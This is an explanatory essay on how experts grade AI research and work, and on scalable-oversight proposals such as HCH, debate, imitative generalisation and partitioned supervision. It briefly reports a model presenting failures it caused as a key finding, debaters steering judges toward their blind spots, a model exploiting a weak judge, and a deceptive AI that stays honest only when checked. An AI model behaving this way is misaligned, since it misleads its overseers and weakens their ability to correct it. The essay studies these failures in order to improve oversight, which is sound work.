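Epoch later wrote down more of its standard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored models by the share of rubric items they met, with the rubric listing what Epoch would judge an employee on. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that this October round covered six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

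Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the items does not put the models 65% of the way to automation, because the items they met may be the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return any answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A colleague would reject a report like this even if it met criteria for clarity, structure and working code.

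Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch's staff graded six newer models by hand in November, and none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index Epoch calculates from many benchmarks. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let them replace the human graders.

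The 17-point difference could mean that staff notice qualities that most benchmarks miss. It could also partly reflect chance or the graders' taste. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 would then be hard to attribute to chance alone, but the true gap could easily be 5 points or 30. More tasks would narrow that range but would not remove any preference the graders share for one model's style. To remove that, Epoch would need outside graders who did not know which model had produced each output.

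### Researchers who grade an answer to their own question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when data in tables has changed in character. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for using the model and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers, and so knew the subject closely, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

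The reviewers rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and the reviewers found the agents' early ideas similar to their own. But the agents dropped the most ambitious ideas within hours, after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent tried a few ways to detect changed data, failed, and concluded that no method of that kind would work, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

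The human reviewers gave detailed reasons, so their criticisms can be compared with a model's. Each agent had its own AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft, although a more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early ones. The agent's own reviewer eventually raised many of the human experts' points, for example that the traits studied in the personas paper were "hand-picked". However, it listed the most damaging problems among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important, adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research.

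The human experts and the AI reviewers shared many criteria, but the experts knew which faults were fatal. This suggests that how much a fault matters is hard to write down. A rubric can include weights, but the right weight may depend on the paper. For example, a small dataset is a minor weakness in some studies but ruins others.

#### Could the reviewers have been unfair?

The reviewers are co-authors of the study by Kirgis and colleagues. They had spent months on their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they might have favoured their own approach. Some members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help.

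Bias is an unlikely explanation for the rejections. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review. One had no figures in its main text, compared with 15 in the original authors' paper. The agents' own AI reviewers rated the final drafts below the bar for acceptance. When the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the new agent also ran experiments that were too small and made no novel contribution.

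The AI reviewers' agreement with the experts is weaker support than it seems. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would also have agreed, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. A stronger test would mix the agents' papers with human papers on the same questions, remove the authors' names and send them to other specialists. The team has released the reviews and invites outside experts to judge the work, but it is withholding one agent's paper until the matching human paper is public.

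Written reasons did not establish why the agents failed. The study's co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgment or tended to stick to an early conclusion. A developer who trained a model to be more creative might therefore be fixing the wrong problem, even though the verdict that the agents failed was right.

### What anyone checked

| | Form of the judgment | Reasons | Check on the judgment |
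|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye screening | Grades | Discussed when specialists disagreed | None beyond the photographs |
| Intensive care | Labels | None | Survival, which the labels did not describe |
| GDPval | Choice between two pieces of work | Not part of the win rate | Agreement between graders |
| Epoch AI | Rubric items, graded by staff | The items themselves | Use of the output, for one task |
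| Kirgis and colleagues | Review scores | Written reviews | AI reviews and a repeated run |

Of the professional evaluations, Epoch AI's comes closest to an outcome check. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the staff had graded too generously, they would find out when they had to correct the charts, whereas graders get no such feedback from an experiment that ends with a score.

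Using a model also shows how much work it takes to check and correct its output, which neither a win rate nor the share of rubric items met measures. A model that meets most of the criteria may save no time if an expert has to find and fix the remaining errors. Ho gave up on his article because it had so many small errors.

But what people choose to use is an imperfect guide to quality. Staff may keep a tool because it is cheap, and they may never notice a plausible error in a chart. Removing each task once a model can do it also means the average score could stay at 65% while AI takes over more of the work. Models also change faster than experts can carefully grade them. By the time Kirgis and colleagues published their results for Opus 4.8, they were already planning to test its successors, and each new test will need experts willing to spend days reading the results.

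## Proposals for overseeing AI whose judgments experts cannot check

Suppose an AI system trained on millions of mammograms flags one that every radiologist considers normal, and gives no reason they recognise. It may have detected a cancer that people cannot yet see, or it may be reacting to a quirk of the scanner. The radiologists' reading cannot settle this, because their reading is what is in question, and waiting to see whether cancer appears could take years.

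Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks where people cannot judge the results unaided. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect this to be hardest on tasks that have no clear criteria and that people judge with systematic errors. Training removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so those that remain are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. One proposal, weak-to-strong generalization, relies on the model to do better than the human labels it is trained on. Others try to improve people's judgments.

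### Splitting a question into parts

Decomposition divides a question nobody can judge as a whole into parts a person can judge. For example, to decide whether a company should sign a 500-page contract, one person could ask others what each clause commits the company to, and those people could ask others about definitions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano extended this idea in HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), where a person answers a question with the help of simulated copies of herself, each of which can consult further copies. Christiano hopes such a system would be better informed than any simpler computation it examines, including the AI model it oversees.

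Alex Zhu questioned this in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a 2019 post on the Alignment Forum. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of which seemed to come to him in flashes of insight. Zhu accepted that step-by-step reasoning can verify such results, since later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them. But he saw no reason to think it could reproduce the intuition that found them. If it can't, HCH would know less than an AI that reasoned as Ramanujan did.

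One reply was that the flashes of insight are exaggerated. In a famous anecdote, someone asks Ramanujan about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that gave every solution, and said he had known the form of the answer as soon as he heard the problem. But the two totals are equal when 2x² = n(n + 1), which is the same as

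(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1

This is a Pell equation, a standard type that mathematicians solve with continued fractions. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288. The commenter thinks an experienced mathematician could see the connection within a minute. The commenter also cites Bruce Berndt, who worked through the proofs of Ramanujan's early notebooks and is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

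Ramanujan's results had proofs, so other people could eventually check them without sharing his intuition. This weakens the Ramanujan example more than the objection, because nobody can prove that a mammogram is abnormal or that a reply will comfort someone in despair.

Another commenter suggested that HCH could study the AI, find out how its intuition works and reproduce it. This seemed possible but would perhaps take a lot of effort. Christiano had assumed that HCH would need at most a fixed multiple of the effort it takes to simulate the AI, and the effort of reverse engineering might grow much faster than that. A third suggestion was to reject any computation that HCH cannot understand within its budget. This is safer, but it would reject the unexplained mammogram alerts along with the scanner quirks.

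An overseer could also trust an AI's intuition because of its track record, as mathematicians might have trusted Ramanujan's after proving a sample of his claims. The overseer would check the AI's judgments against outcomes instead of asking for explanations. This is safe only if the AI is as reliable on cases nobody can check as on cases people can check, and a deceptive AI would have reason to be honest only when people can check.

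Splitting a task can also prevent experts from using the skill that made them useful. Radiologists' first impression of a mammogram depends on the whole image, so a reader who saw one small square at a time would probably not form one. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* points out that when each person sees only a little information, someone first has to work out how to divide the task into small enough pieces. The answers then have to be combined, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that existing methods have no good way to do this when the evidence is correlated. For example, five sub-answers that all rest on the same faulty scan should together count as about one piece of evidence.

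### Debate

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. The judge doesn't have to find the flaws in an argument, because the opponent has an incentive to point them out. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, training both systems to win should make them honest.

#### When the argument ends in a verdict

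Suppose two AI systems debate whether a mammogram shows cancer. After several rounds, they agree on everything except whether the tissue in one small patch looks distorted. A radiologist looks at the patch and decides. The debate has narrowed the question to one patch, but its result depends on a judgment she may be unable to explain.

Theorists usually treat the human judge's verdict as given. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) both represent human judgment as an oracle that returns an answer to each question. Debate can take very little of a judge's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that if a circuit of size s can solve a problem, the judge has to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits of the debate. For a circuit with a million components, that is about 23 bits, though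 each mistake matters more when the judge inspects less.

Debaters may also learn which questions the judge tends to get wrong. Suppose a radiologist misjudges 1% of the patches she sees in ordinary work. If a dishonest debater can steer most debates to those patches, she will be wrong in most debates. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this difference between the questions people normally answer and those trained debaters would ask them.

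To limit the damage, the post proposes a rule for debates in which Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may replace the human's answers with his own, but only on a small share ε of questions. Alice can then win only with an argument that still holds if people are wrong on any such share.

A commenter asked how to measure ε when the true answers are unknown. One answer was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions. Another was to raise ε until the method stops being useful, then lower it a little. Another objection is that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few answers that matter for the claim in dispute. If the only evidence that a baby is ill is a nurse's impression of how it looks, and such cases are rare enough, the rule that protects against her mistaken verdicts also lets Bob overrule her every time she is right.

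#### Trials with human judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debating team. The judge chose between two answers to a hard question about a science-fiction story she had not read. Two debaters who had read it argued for opposite answers and could show her short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

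| | Judges right after a debate | Judges right after questioning one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People arguing | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 arguing | 78% | 80% |

When people did the arguing, debates were also shorter than sessions with a single adviser, at 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at lying, which helps explain why debate brought no benefit when GPT-4 argued. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, so Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to help. Stronger dishonest debaters might cancel that gain.

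A trial with newer AI debaters had a more modest result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online. Each person chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, read a debate or questioned one adviser, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 did all the arguing. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

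Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate, a statistically significant gain, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after they questioned an adviser. But with about 92 people reading the debates, as the percentages imply, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debates may have done more to make people doubt false beliefs than to lead them to true ones.

Debate had mixed results with AI judges. Without any induced beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), debate helped a weak AI judge train a stronger model in mathematics. The model quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors when it trained without an opposing critic. Adding the critic kept the judge accurate, and training recovered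 45% of the performance gap. The researchers could measure this because they could check the final answers. They warn that, without constraints, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead.

Neither human trial tested debates that end with an expert making a judgment they cannot explain. Michael and colleagues' judges could read the quotations, and Carro and colleagues' participants were laypeople choosing between factual statements. A suitable test would have pathologists judge debates about biopsies with a known outcome, and compare their accuracy with that of pathologists who only looked at the slides.

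### Hypotheses that people can read

If a model knows something that experts don't, another option is to have it teach them. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described such a method in 2021 under the name imitative generalisation, building on an idea of Christiano's. Instead of training a model to predict labels directly, developers search for a hypothesis z, written so that people can understand it, that lets people predict the labels themselves. The search maximises

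log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

The first term measures how plausible people find the hypothesis. The second adds up, over the labelled cases, the probability that people using the hypothesis give to the correct label yᵢ for case xᵢ. People then apply the best hypothesis to new cases, and a model learns to imitate them.

For the robot trained only on pairs where the larger cube was red, "pick the larger cube" and "pick the red cube" fit the data equally well. With this method, people can read both hypotheses and decide which is more plausible. Their opinion matters much less when one hypothesis fits the data better. Suppose people give the correct label a probability of 0.8 on each of 100 mammograms when they use one hypothesis, and 0.7 when they use another. They would have to find the second hypothesis about 630,000 times as plausible as the first for the method to favor it.

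Biederman and Shiffrar's instruction sheet for chick sexing was a readable hypothesis of this kind. It helped novices but did not cover the rare types. If a model's knowledge can't all be written down, the best readable hypothesis will be less accurate than the model. Spangher and colleagues' written criteria were similarly much worse than their trained model at predicting which stories readers would like.

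A longer hypothesis could capture more, but past some length nobody can read it all. Barnes's version allows a hypothesis so large that people need AI help to explore it, for example through decomposition or debate, which brings back the problems of those methods. A hypothesis could also be a table of thousands of numerical weights. People could apply it correctly without understanding it, but they would have no basis for judging whether it was plausible.

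The method also inherits any shared mistakes in its labels, so learning what radiologists miss would take labels from biopsies or later diagnoses.

### Experts who only rule answers out

Some questions span more fields than any one expert knows. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's problem isn't the heart without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such judgments without knowing the correct answers.

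Suppose each question has K possible answers, and the model is right with probability A. For each question, an expert rules out one wrong answer, and every wrong answer is equally likely to be the one ruled out. When the model is right, it never gives the ruled-out answer. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and the chance that the expert ruled out that one is 1 / (K − 1). The rate q at which the model gives the ruled-out answer is therefore

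q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Solving for A gives

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)q

For example, if there are four possible diagnoses and the model gives the ruled-out one in 30 of 300 cases, q is 0.10 and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%.

Ruled-out answers give a less precise estimate than known answers do. The standard error in this example is 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for 300 cases with known answers. Matching that precision would take about 1,160 ruled-out answers. The number of ruled-out answers needed to match one known answer grows with the number of options and falls as the model's accuracy rises. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it is 71.

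The formula assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out. To ensure this, Yin and colleagues assign one expert to each option, pick an expert at random for each question and ask only whether her option is correct. If she says yes, the case has an ordinary label. If she says no, her option is ruled out. Letting experts choose which option to rule out would break the assumption, because they might pick the most obviously wrong one, which the model rarely gives. If the model in the example always chooses the most tempting wrong answer when it errs, and experts rule that answer out only 10% of the time, q falls to 0.03 and the estimate rises to 91%, although the model is still right only 70% of the time.

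The estimate also depends on the experts being right about the answers they rule out. If 5% of those answers are correct, and the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the model's, q is 0.13 and the estimate drops to 61%. If the model tends to make the same mistakes as the experts, those errors go unnoticed and the estimate can be too high.

Yin and colleagues tested this with ruled-out answers generated from the answer keys of existing benchmarks rather than by experts, so every answer was correctly ruled out. On medical exam questions, 300 of them gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.7%, which matched the accuracy calculated from all the known answers. They also used the scores to choose between automatically designed AI workflows, which did better than hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. For each benchmark, they tried both the raw and the corrected score and reported the better result.

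The approach suits tacit knowledge because a cardiologist can rule out heart disease without explaining how she knows. She may also have had good feedback on that narrow question, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions require. But the approach needs questions with a fixed set of answers, and judging an essay or a research plan can rarely be reduced to such questions.

### Research on human error

AISI's research agenda on human supervision starts from the mistakes human judges make. In *Cognitive Science*, the institute asks whether training signals improve if developers give more weight to confident verdicts, pool several people's verdicts, let people discuss before judging, or give them more time to reflect. Carro and colleagues' trial offers early evidence on the first three, though it measured people's accuracy and did not train a model.

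| Method | Accuracy after reading a debate |
|---|---|
| Individual judgments | 61.3% |
| Only judgments with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 | 75.0% |
| Majority vote | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 65.3% |

Keeping only confident judgments helped most, but it discarded 72% of all judgments. Pooling added little. The groups in the last two rows come from a reanalysis of the same participants' answers. Michael and colleagues' judges were right in only 88% of the debates where they said they were at least 95% sure, and weighting by confidence would make matters worse where experts confidently share a mistake.

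In Carro and colleagues' study, people who talked in small groups after reading a debate were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. But when the retinal specialists in Krause and colleagues' study discussed cases, they found many cases of disease that a majority vote had missed. One possible reason is that a specialist could point to a lesion her colleagues had overlooked, while the people in Carro and colleagues' study had all read the same debate and had little to add. Discussion may therefore help mainly when judges have noticed different things.

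The closest evidence about time comes from Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, along with GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look into. Participants' final answers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, so accepting GPT-4's answers would have worked as well.

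After the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many took finding no contrary evidence as support for the answer. On average they also became surer of the correct answer, but that could be just because they came to trust a system that was usually right. Every participant did the research, so the experiment cannot show how less time would have affected accuracy. Experts might also use the time better.

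AISI's questions assume that each output has a quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it yet. This is reasonable for a mammogram, since the patient either has cancer or doesn't, but doubtful for the case where three psychiatrists disagreed about whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI. If the psychiatrists want different things from a reply, neither confidence weights nor longer reflection will reveal a correct score. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), which AISI also publishes, lists contested values as a separate problem from the limits of people's expertise.

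### What each proposal requires

| Proposal | Stated reasons | Reliable verdicts | Outcome checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Yes, to divide the question and combine the answers | Yes, on every part | Only to trust an intuition that nobody can explain |
| Debate | From the debaters, but not from the judge | Yes, on the points where arguments end | To test whether the honest side wins |
| Imitative generalisation | Yes, as a hypothesis people can read | Yes, about which hypotheses are plausible | Yes, if the model is to learn what experts miss |
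| Partitioned supervision | No | Yes, within each expert's own field | No, if the experts are reliable |
| Weighting and pooling verdicts | No | Better than chance, with errors that differ between people | To find out which method works |
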